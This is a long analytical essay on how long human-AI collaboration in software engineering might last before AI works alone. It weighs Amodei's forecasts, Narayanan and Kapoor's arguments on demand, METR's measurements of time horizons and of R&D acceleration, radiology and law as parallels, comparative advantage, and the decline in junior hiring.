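New York collects broader data on layoffs linked to automation. Employers there must notify the state of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation". In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that by late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in the state.

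Employers may be under-reporting, since ticking the box invites bad publicity and leaving it blank seems to carry little risk. Many of the same employers have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than being short of money. I trust the notices a little more than the press releases, but neither measures AI's effect well, and the notices also leave out graduates whom companies never hired.

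### The case that demand will keep growing

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Amodei and expect more engineers in the long run. They think demand for software is highly price elastic, and that AI is a poor substitute for engineers because it speeds up writing code but leaves people to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Cheaper software should then lead to more software and more engineers. They point out that US programming employment grew from almost nothing in 1950 to millions while programming tools kept improving. Farm employment fell as farming tools improved because people can only eat so much.

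Demand for software has grown enormously, but the historical growth alone doesn't show how much lower software prices contributed, because computers were also getting cheaper and more widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor give no measured elasticity, so their argument doesn't establish that it is above 1, let alone the 2.4 needed when labour makes up half the price of software. They do point out that most engineers already work outside the software industry, writing programs for their employer's own use. This favours the lower threshold, because the cost of such a program is mostly salaries and should fall nearly as fast as the cost of the labour.

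Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence suggests that demand differs by market. A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub found that agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30 per cent. Its researchers also found that people weren't using the resulting mobile apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have plenty of manual processes to turn into software. That seems right to me, and it means engineers who make games or phone apps have less reason for optimism than those who work for insurers.

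Their treatment of layoffs is less convincing. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of it and another 39 per cent had made smaller ones. They take this as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story. That may be true, but the jobs are still gone. If the executives are wrong, they may have to hire again, which would account for some of the demand for engineers in the next few years.

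### Rising compared with what?

"Demand may go up" could mean that there will be more engineering jobs than there are now, or more than there would have been without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study by Federal Reserve economists that separates the two. US employment of "coders", a broad group defined by skills, has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the economists estimate it would have without AI. Over three years, that leaves about 9 per cent fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. The study doesn't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may be running their own companies.

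Amodei's premise just about holds under the first meaning. The official number of developers was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023, and postings have risen since, although the stall at technology companies makes me doubt that the rise will last. Under the second meaning, the Federal Reserve estimate is evidence against the premise, but it mostly reflects the years before coding agents were widely used. Under either meaning, the gains have gone mainly to senior engineers. Graduates looking for a first job have lost out, and by the employers' count, so have programmers who mainly turn other people's designs into code.

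Employment and pay are most informative together. If companies want more engineers, both should rise. If pay rises while employment falls, engineers are probably leaving the profession or too few are entering it. If both weaken relative to other work, demand is falling. In 2025, the number of developers rose slightly and their pay grew more slowly than other workers', which doesn't fit any of these patterns neatly. Official figures for 2026 will take months to arrive.

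Payroll records could give an answer sooner. Researchers could compare firms that adopted coding agents early with similar firms that adopted them late, and count engineers of each age before and after. To test the elasticity argument, they would also need to know what the firms' software cost and how much of it customers bought. If the early adopters' costs fell by half but customers didn't buy twice as much of their software, those firms would need fewer engineers.

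## How brief the phase might be

Amodei has never put a number on "very brief", but his other forecasts give a rough idea of what he meant. He described the centaur phase and its end at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, eleven months before he used the term with Douthat. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to write 90 per cent of code in "three to six months", and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Programmers would still decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other people's code and whether its design was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive while they still had these tasks to do, but that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

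In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his other name for the "country of geniuses", could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be much further off. He also wrote that AI might build its own successor without human help in one to two years. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered powerful AI likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer".

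| When he said it | What he forecast | His timing | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | "three to six months" | June to September 2025 |
| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | twelve months ("may") | March 2026 |
| March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | 2027 to 2029 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years" | 2027 to 2028, or later |
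| February 2026, to Douthat | A "country of geniuses" | one or two years, perhaps five | 2027 to 2031 |
| February 2026, to Patel | End-to-end coding | "one or two years" | 2027 to 2028 |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | "a year or two longer" | 2027 to 2028 |

Amodei's implied dates for very capable AI hardly changed between March 2025 and June 2026, which is to his credit, since forecasts of this kind often slip by a year every year. His dates may have slipped somewhat before then. In January 2026 he said "1–2 years" and presented this as a repeat of what he had written in late 2024. If he meant it literally both times, his earliest date is now about a year later.

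The forecast most relevant to engineers is the one to Patel. In Dwarkesh Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, a podcast interview that came out the day after Douthat's, Amodei complained that people kept misreading his predictions about code. He set out a series of steps that he considered very different from each other:

1. The model writes 90 per cent of the lines of code.
2. It writes all of them.
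3. It does 90 per cent of engineers' tasks end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. It does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 per cent.

Amodei said he thinks the last step "will happen", but he gave no date. His estimate of "one or two years" was for end-to-end coding, the third or fourth step. Even after the fourth step, he expected engineers to have new, higher-level work as managers.

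On Amodei's account, the centaur phase should continue after AI can code end to end, provided that human managers improve on what the agents would do without them. If the phase began around the start of 2026, when engineers became supervisors, it would last until at least 2027 or 2028, and then for as long as managing remains useful. Two to four years is a fair reading, though he has never committed to that figure. Counting from the first chatbots in 2023 would add about three years. Either way, he expects the phase to be much shorter than the decade or so for which human-computer teams stayed ahead in chess.

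### How the 90 per cent forecast turned out

Amodei told Patel that his March 2025 forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He remembered making it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven, so his deadline was earlier than he implied.

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged across the company as of May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast and at least eight months after its deadline. Some teams were above that average, and Claude Code's own team reached about 90 per cent. The figure also excludes scripts that people run once and discard, which agents probably write even more often. But the forecast did not come true on time for the company as a whole unless the true share of merged code was well above 80 per cent.

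The forecast was good in another way, because Amodei correctly predicted an enormous change that most people would not have expected. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

Amodei hadn't limited the forecast to Anthropic, and it was less accurate elsewhere. The figures of 75 per cent at Google and 65 per cent at Snap both come from 2026 reports, and these are technology companies with strong reasons to adopt AI early. For programmers in general, the forecast of 90 per cent by September 2025 was almost certainly wrong. The second part, about essentially all code by March 2026, was wrong even for Anthropic as a whole, though he had hedged it with "may" and some engineers there had stopped writing code.

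The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of when the centaur phase will end. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, already write all the code that computers run. Nobody concludes from this that programmers are unnecessary. Amodei agreed and called the share of lines "a very weak criterion".

Synergy depends on whether the result would have been worse without the human, which the share of code written by AI does not measure. That share could reach 100 per cent in the middle of the centaur phase, if engineers still improve the result by stopping agents from building the wrong thing. It could also stay at 50 per cent after the phase has ended, if agents would have written the engineers' half equally well.

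Total output is a poor guide too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that such gains don't translate directly into progress, because the parts of the job other than coding limit it.

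### Longer tasks and faster progress

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known evidence that AI may soon be able to do the remaining parts of the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals did most of them to establish how long each takes a person. An agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

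According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The last step is three doublings in a year, or one every four months, compared with one every seven months in the earlier trend. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. Lee (2026) had suggested a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

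If the horizon continued to double every four months from 12 hours in early 2026, it would reach a 40-hour working week that autumn and a working month of about 170 hours around May 2027. If it doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would reach a working month in spring 2028. Amodei's estimate of one or two years for end-to-end coding is therefore close to an extrapolation of the trend.

But an agent at its 50 per cent horizon fails half the time, and that is where a human partner is most likely to help. By the checking inequality, someone who repaired half of its failures could spoil up to half of its successes without lowering the overall success rate. A longer horizon mostly shifts the human's contribution from hour-long jobs to week-long ones. The phase would end when the agent became so reliable on all the jobs worth doing that a human could no longer improve the results. METR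 doesn't publish a horizon for 99 per cent reliability, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

The other main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewed scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or three times.

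The measurement behind this combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The last figure may be lower because Anthropic had been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison.

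Suppose the abilities that agents still need to make engineers redundant would have taken four years to develop at the old pace. They would take two years at twice that pace, and just under three at 1.4 times. Across the full range, they would take from a year and a half to more than three and a half years. The four-year figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, so METR's result makes a short phase more likely but doesn't show how short it would be.

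Progress could also speed up again. The team guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If better models help to build better models, each remaining step could take less time than the one before.

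Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling also applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. And the assessment is evidence that the centaur phase was not over at Anthropic in October. According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Staff did describe "signs of life", but most of the speed-up still seemed to come from AI helping people.

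### Slow adoption

Amodei himself stresses that companies take time to adopt AI. Patel countered that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Companies hire people all the time, Patel argued, and an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with its copies.

Amodei replied that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. A developer can start using Claude Code immediately, while a large company first needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. He said startups adopt a new product many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales".

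He is probably right about that, but slow adoption mostly prolongs jobs rather than the centaur phase. Some of the obstacles he listed do affect synergy, though, because they leave the engineer supplying something the agent doesn't have. An agent may lack permission to use a system, or may need an engineer to tell it that an old program checks every release and has to be rewritten first. The phase could therefore end at Anthropic or a small startup years before it ends at an insurer with forty-year-old software.

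### Work that nobody can easily test

Amodei told Patel that he was "very confident on tasks that can be verified", such as writing code to pass a test. He was slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, where the result is hard to judge.

Patel objected that an engineer's job includes work of the second kind. Amodei answered that writing long memos about a grand vision is part of the company's job rather than the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. This answer makes his forecast easier to meet. Somebody still has to decide what the company should build, and a human and an AI may do that better together for a long time, whether or not the human is called a software engineer.

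The time-horizon tasks leave out most of this work. METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and likened them to work that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) adds that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a standard benchmark built from real bug reports. Newer models score close to 100 per cent on that benchmark. A reviewer would still have plenty to contribute if close to half of their passing changes were unacceptable, but the rejected changes probably came from older models.

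AI models may also become better than engineers at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human had erred, the test can't show that the model has better judgement overall. But the improvement within five months is a reason to doubt that the need for human judgement will protect engineers' jobs for long.

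### A deliberate slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, because AI was "advancing drastically faster" and safety work needed time to catch up. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. If the same delay applied to coding, it could roughly double his estimate of one or two years for the centaur phase.

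In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits on using AI to build better AI, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, whereas the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days.

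These delays would have different effects on the length of the phase. Suppose agents need four more generations of models before engineers stop adding anything, and each generation takes six months. Waiting 14 days each time would extend those two years by less than two months. Waiting 60 to 90 days would extend them by eight to twelve months, though the true delay would be shorter because people could keep using the older models to work on the next one. The one-off delay of six weeks is about a third of the time it takes the time horizon to double.

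The measures Anthropic has adopted on its own could lengthen the phase by a few months at most, and even that gain could disappear if rivals didn't slow down. A binding law could lengthen it more, but by early December 2026 it was only a proposal. Companies could still adopt existing models during such a slowdown. Engineers would have more time to adapt, which was the concern Amodei raised with Douthat, but employers would also have more time to work out which jobs current agents can do.

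### What he has said since February

In June 2026 Amodei predicted that the software industry would grow even though some established companies would lose out, according to a summary of Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This fits his remark that demand for engineers may go up, but the industry could also grow while employing fewer engineers.

Amodei's two essays on pacing are mainly about safety, though the first lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn the claim about the centaur phase since February, or to have given it a date. In September he said that AI had been speeding up since roughly the summer, which suggests that, without a slowdown, he would now expect the phase to be shorter than he did in February.

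### How anyone would know that it had ended

The clearest sign that the centaur phase had ended would be that human review no longer improved the results. A company could test this by skipping review for a random half of its agents' low-risk changes and comparing the two halves, but none seems to have published such a comparison by December 2026.

Engineers should also find less to correct as the end of the phase approaches, and this has begun. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. If these figures are treated as Claude's accuracy when working alone, a human who repaired half of the failures would have improved the overall result at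 26 per cent even if they spoiled every success. At 76 per cent, the same person would have to spoil fewer than about 16 per cent of the successes to improve it. That margin for error was much smaller than six months earlier, but still comfortable.

Fewer corrections can also mean that people have stopped checking. It would be more convincing if companies no longer required human approval for important code and had no more failures than before. Anthropic is part of the way there, since an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human review. But it would have missed the other two thirds, so the test gives little reason to let it work alone.

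The centaur phase would end for engineers who build AI models when a model could develop its successor without them. According to METR's evidence, that had not happened by October 2026.

If the phase ends first inside an AI company, people elsewhere may learn of it late. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version of the same report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

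## Whether software ends with the machine alone, and what that leaves for programmers

One reason engines took over chess completely is that chess is easy for a machine to practise. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and an engine can play itself millions of times without human help. Leela, one of the two players in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated team, learned the game this way.

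Part of software engineering resembles chess. A program passes its tests or fails them, so an AI company can give a model the same coding problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. The rest of the job is less like chess. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its nurses. The head nurse explains the limit on night shifts but forgets to mention that two of the nurses share a car. A month later, the union negotiates a new rule about weekends. The program also miscounts the hours of anyone working on the night the clocks change, which nobody notices until the autumn. An agent could deliver a program that passed every test that day and still have built the wrong thing. Brooker (2026), a software engineer, writes that many of the constraints on an experienced engineer's work "come directly from human irrationality", and that dealing with them takes empathy.

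Most of these differences would delay the end of the centaur phase rather than prevent it. An agent can ask the head nurse more questions and change the program when the union's rule changes. Faults that appear late slow learning, because months may pass before anyone knows a decision was bad. But companies have years of records of old failures, which they could use for training.

Two other differences from chess could last much longer. The first is that the rules of chess fix the goal, while the hospital's staff have to decide how much extra cost they will accept to share out the weekends fairly. No AI, however intelligent, can settle that for them, because the answer depends on what they want. That keeps a person involved for good, although the person could be a hospital manager rather than a programmer. The second is that somebody has to answer for the schedule if it leaves a ward without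 staff. Whether that has to be a human depends on law and custom more than on what AI can do.

Software also has no equivalent of the draw in chess, where a slightly better move adds nothing if the game is drawn anyway. Even a slight improvement to a program is useful, so a small human contribution could keep its value for longer than it did in chess.

Chess is a poor guide to employment in software, because professional chess players kept their jobs for a reason that doesn't apply to programmers. Carlsen would lose to a free chess engine on a phone, but spectators want to watch people play, and sponsors pay to reach those spectators. A hospital that uses scheduling software, by contrast, only needs the schedule to work. If agents write better software without programmers, hardly anyone will pay programmers just to watch them work.

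### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most detailed argument that software engineering won't end up being done by machines alone. They describe an engineer's work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means working out what the problem is, what to build and in what order. Executing means designing the program and writing the code. Delivering means testing the code, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. Engineers move back and forth between the three during a project. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone won't be enough to compress deciding and delivering.

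They start from the premise that writing code was never what held engineers up. They cite a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. According to a breakdown in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the developers spent about 15 per cent of a typical day reading or writing code, 14 per cent debugging, 8 per cent running tests and 2 per cent on documentation. If an agent did all of that instantly and perfectly, the other 61 per cent of the day would remain, so the developers would get through their work only about 1.6 times as fast.

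This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process you can't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Amodei has also used it, at an event that Lichtenberg (2026) reported on in May in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

The same thing happened in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, where agents increased code eightfold but releases by much less. Pull requests, the stage in between, rose by 65 per cent with agents that a developer works with directly, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Most of the extra code was evidently held up before it reached users. This is good evidence of where the bottleneck is now, but it can't show that the bottleneck will stay there.

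Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument that people will keep a role in software. They accept that companies will delegate more decisions to AI as it improves. But once one company can delegate a decision, so can its competitors, and making it well no longer gives anyone an advantage. People therefore move on to harder decisions, and since software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this. A slide that Narayanan showed in July goes further. Fortune (2026) describes it as two burgers, where the one for work after AI has a sliver of meat between larger buns.

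The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will remain better than AI at each new level of decision, or at least add something to AI's choices. In centaur chess, people also moved up, from checking moves to deciding which engine to trust, and then programs learned to choose between engines. Anthropic's own staffing is also a puzzle for the argument. Hochstein notes with surprise that Anthropic now has seventeen engineers for each product manager, and that the ratio is rising. If deciding what to build takes up more of the work, you might expect more product managers, since that is their job. Perhaps the engineers are making more of those decisions themselves.

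Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delivery has two parts, only one of which is a prediction about technology. They say that today's AI is too unreliable for a company to ship important code that nobody has fully tested and understood. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, in which only 44 per cent of the agents' code survived into the users' saved changes. When users accepted agents' work with little or no supervision, the changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. The developers chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and people who don't supervise their agents may be less skilled to begin with. Still, this is evidence that the human was contributing something. But unreliability is a limit on capability that better models could remove.

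They also say that society can choose to keep humans accountable through law, policy and shared norms, even if AI becomes reliable. The engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. This could well happen, but on its own it would preserve the engineer's job without prolonging the centaur phase.

Amodei essentially predicts that models will learn the rest of the job too. In his January essay, he bases this on how companies train AI. An ordinary machine's gaps are permanent. If it makes widgets but can't load its own raw material, people load it, and the factory makes many more widgets. AI companies, by contrast, look for the gaps in each model, collect tasks that expose them, and train the next model on those tasks.

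That method should work well for much of delivery, where a test environment can show whether an installation succeeded. It is harder to apply to deciding what to build. A company could judge those decisions by sales or by how many users stay, but those results take months and depend on many other things. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger on testing and integration than on choosing goals, where Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing, though it remains open whether the person choosing will be an engineer.

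Some people expect lawyers to build legal software and accountants to build accounting software, with agents doing the engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They point out that people hoped the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would let everyone program, but this never happened because the hard part was judgement rather than learning the language. This history may be a weaker guide than they think, since agents can ask a lawyer what the program is for and test the result, which none of those languages could do.

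They also note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator, although new technology made others obsolete. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts the end of a particular job. Amodei would reply that no earlier machine could do as wide a range of mental work as AI can.

### Radiologists and lawyers

Douthat raised a different objection in the interview. He said people might choose to stay in the centaur phase even when the machine could manage alone, and mentioned radiologists. Amodei answered that this would vary between professions, and that writing code doesn't need a human touch. He is surely right about code, since most people who use a program never meet whoever wrote it.

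Radiology is the standard example of a failed prediction about AI and jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent since his prediction. In March there were about 4,333 openings, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year.

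A different estimate, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so real pay rose by about a tenth. The number of training places is still growing too. Hospitals offered 1,241 in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The share they filled slipped from 98.4 to 97.6 per cent, a drop equal to about ten places.

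The official forecast for radiology is less impressive. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the field to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations. The bureau's latest ten-year projection for software developers is 10 per cent growth. If these forecasts are evidence that radiologists' jobs are safe, they are stronger evidence that developers' jobs are.

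Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several reasons why radiologists have kept their jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. And there are more scans to read, partly because AI has made imaging cheaper and faster. Case loads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to get through more scans rather than to replace the people reading them, according to the market study described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Patients' liking for a human touch isn't the main reason radiologists have kept their jobs, as many patients never meet the person who reads their scan.

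Radiology is a fair parallel for much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because software engineers also do several kinds of work and demand for software may also grow as it gets cheaper. But most software has no equivalent of the payment rule, and radiology isn't evidence that the human improves the result. In the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, or no better, whenever the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

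Law has even stronger rules. In US federal courts, a company can't appear without a licensed lawyer, and the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents. Even if an AI model wrote the entire argument, a human would still have to sign it. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper on work in a world where AI is more productive at everything, divides such protections into "preference limits", where people like having a human do the work, and "moral limits", where they think a human has to exercise judgement. Sentencing a defendant is probably an example of the second. Neither applies to most programming, although regulators require human approval for some software, such as the code that controls an aircraft.

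Even a strict rule protects the role more than the number of jobs. Suppose a lawyer used to spend 20 hours writing a document and now spends two hours checking one. The rule still requires a lawyer, but the firm needs fewer lawyers unless clients want ten times as many documents.

### What an hour of review is worth

The third limit on automation in the same paper is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if that other person is better at everything. An engineer can therefore still have useful work to do when AI is better at every part of the job.

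Suppose that in an hour an AI system can build 10 features or review 10, while an engineer can build one or review four. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to review one feature, the AI could build a whole feature, while the engineer could build only a quarter of one. The engineer should therefore review. If a company has ten hours of AI time and ten hours of an engineer's time, and needs 40 reviews, the possible results are as follows.

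| Arrangement | Reviews | Features |
|---|---|---|
| AI does everything | 40 | 60 |
| Engineer builds features, AI does the rest | 40 | 70 |
| Engineer reviews, AI builds features | 40 | 100 |

The engineer's ten hours of reviewing add 40 features, but the company could get the same 40 by buying four more hours of AI. An hour of the engineer's reviewing is therefore worth at most 0.4 of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs $100, the company won't pay the engineer more than $40 an hour. If the price falls to $10, the ceiling falls to $4, even though the engineer reviews as well as before.

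The ceiling applies only if the AI's reviews are as good as the engineer's. An engineer who catches faults that the AI would miss, however long it looked, can charge more. Chess has no equivalent of the division of labour in the table, because a game has one board and one move at a time, so a weaker player can't take over the easy moves to free the engine for something else. The chess analogy therefore leaves out one way engineers could stay employed after AI overtakes them, and the fall in pay that might come with it.

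In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks that most people could have well-paid jobs. For that to hold in the example, AI time would have to stay expensive, perhaps because many more valuable uses compete for the same chips. If an hour of AI time cost $500, the engineer could earn up to $200.

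Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the long-run result in a formal model where AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay can't exceed

*A* × the computing power needed to replicate the work

where *A* is the extra output that one more unit of computing power would produce. In the example, the second quantity is 0.4 of an AI hour.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people while AI does the rest. If AI builds more features every year, somebody has to review them, and a fixed number of engineers can't keep up. AI must then do reviews too, and the cost of its reviews sets the pay of human reviewers. People might keep some work to themselves if the economy can grow without more of it, as may be true of crafts or hospitality, but the cost of having AI do that work still limits their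 pay.

Restrepo's conclusion about wages is less bleak than the fall from $40 to $4 suggests. In the model, the cost of replicating each kind of work eventually stabilises, and average wages end up higher than before such AI existed. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, so this evidence doesn't come from a complete outsider.

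Amodei has relied less on comparative advantage over time. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (Manton, 2024) quotes Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he wrote that people "today" can "still contribute through comparative advantage". In January 2026, he wrote that this logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless for AI to trade with them.

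Suppose the AI in the example becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, so it can do 1,000 reviews in an hour. The engineer's four reviews now save it about 14 seconds. If sending the code to the engineer and reading the answers takes the AI longer than that, the company is better off without the engineer, even if they work for free.

### Where the next supervisors come from

Companies that hire fewer junior engineers save money now but may have nobody to supervise their agents later, a point Hochstein makes about Anthropic. Anthropic's hiring managers look for judgement, which engineers have usually acquired by doing routine work for several years and seeing what went wrong. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

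Applicants already face a version of this problem. In *The extinction of the junior engineer*, Novati describes one who sent out more than three hundred applications and got four first interviews but no offers. An interviewer said, "We need someone who’s already been through some fires," which is experience people used to get in entry-level jobs.

No single company has much reason to fix this. Suppose a junior engineer costs $150,000 a year and writes routine code that would otherwise cost $120,000. The company in effect pays $30,000 for training. If an agent can write the same code for $10,000, training costs the company $140,000, and the engineer may leave for a competitor as soon as they become useful. So each company would rather hire seniors trained elsewhere.

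How much the fall in junior hiring matters depends on how long the centaur phase lasts. A graduate who starts work now might need five years to become a good supervisor. If the phase lasts only two to four years, it will end before the graduate is trained, and the companies that stopped hiring juniors will have lost little. If it lasts ten years, as in chess, those companies could be short of supervisors for half of it. Anyone who expects a long phase has more reason to worry about junior hiring than Amodei does.

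Medicine avoids the problem by making training compulsory. A US doctor can't practise radiology without a residency, which often takes five or six years, so hospitals keep training people even when AI could do some of the beginners' work. But for the technologists who operate the scanners, Jones (2026) suggests in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI "may be eliminating the way in" by absorbing routine work. This isn't yet visible in the figures, as the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of these technologists than is normal for a labour market its size. Jones directs career programmes at the University of California, San Francisco, which now pays $15,000 per trainee to train existing employees for the job over 18 months.

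Software companies could pay for training in the same way instead of relying on routine work to cover the cost. A junior could review an agent's change, write down what is wrong with it, and compare notes with a senior. But seniors' attention is already scarce, and training juniors would leave less of it for the agents.

### Amodei's remedies

Amodei fears that work will change faster than people can adapt. In his account of farming, machines first made farmers more productive, then did parts of the job while farmers did more of what was left, and finally did nearly all of it. Employment in farming collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI going the same way.

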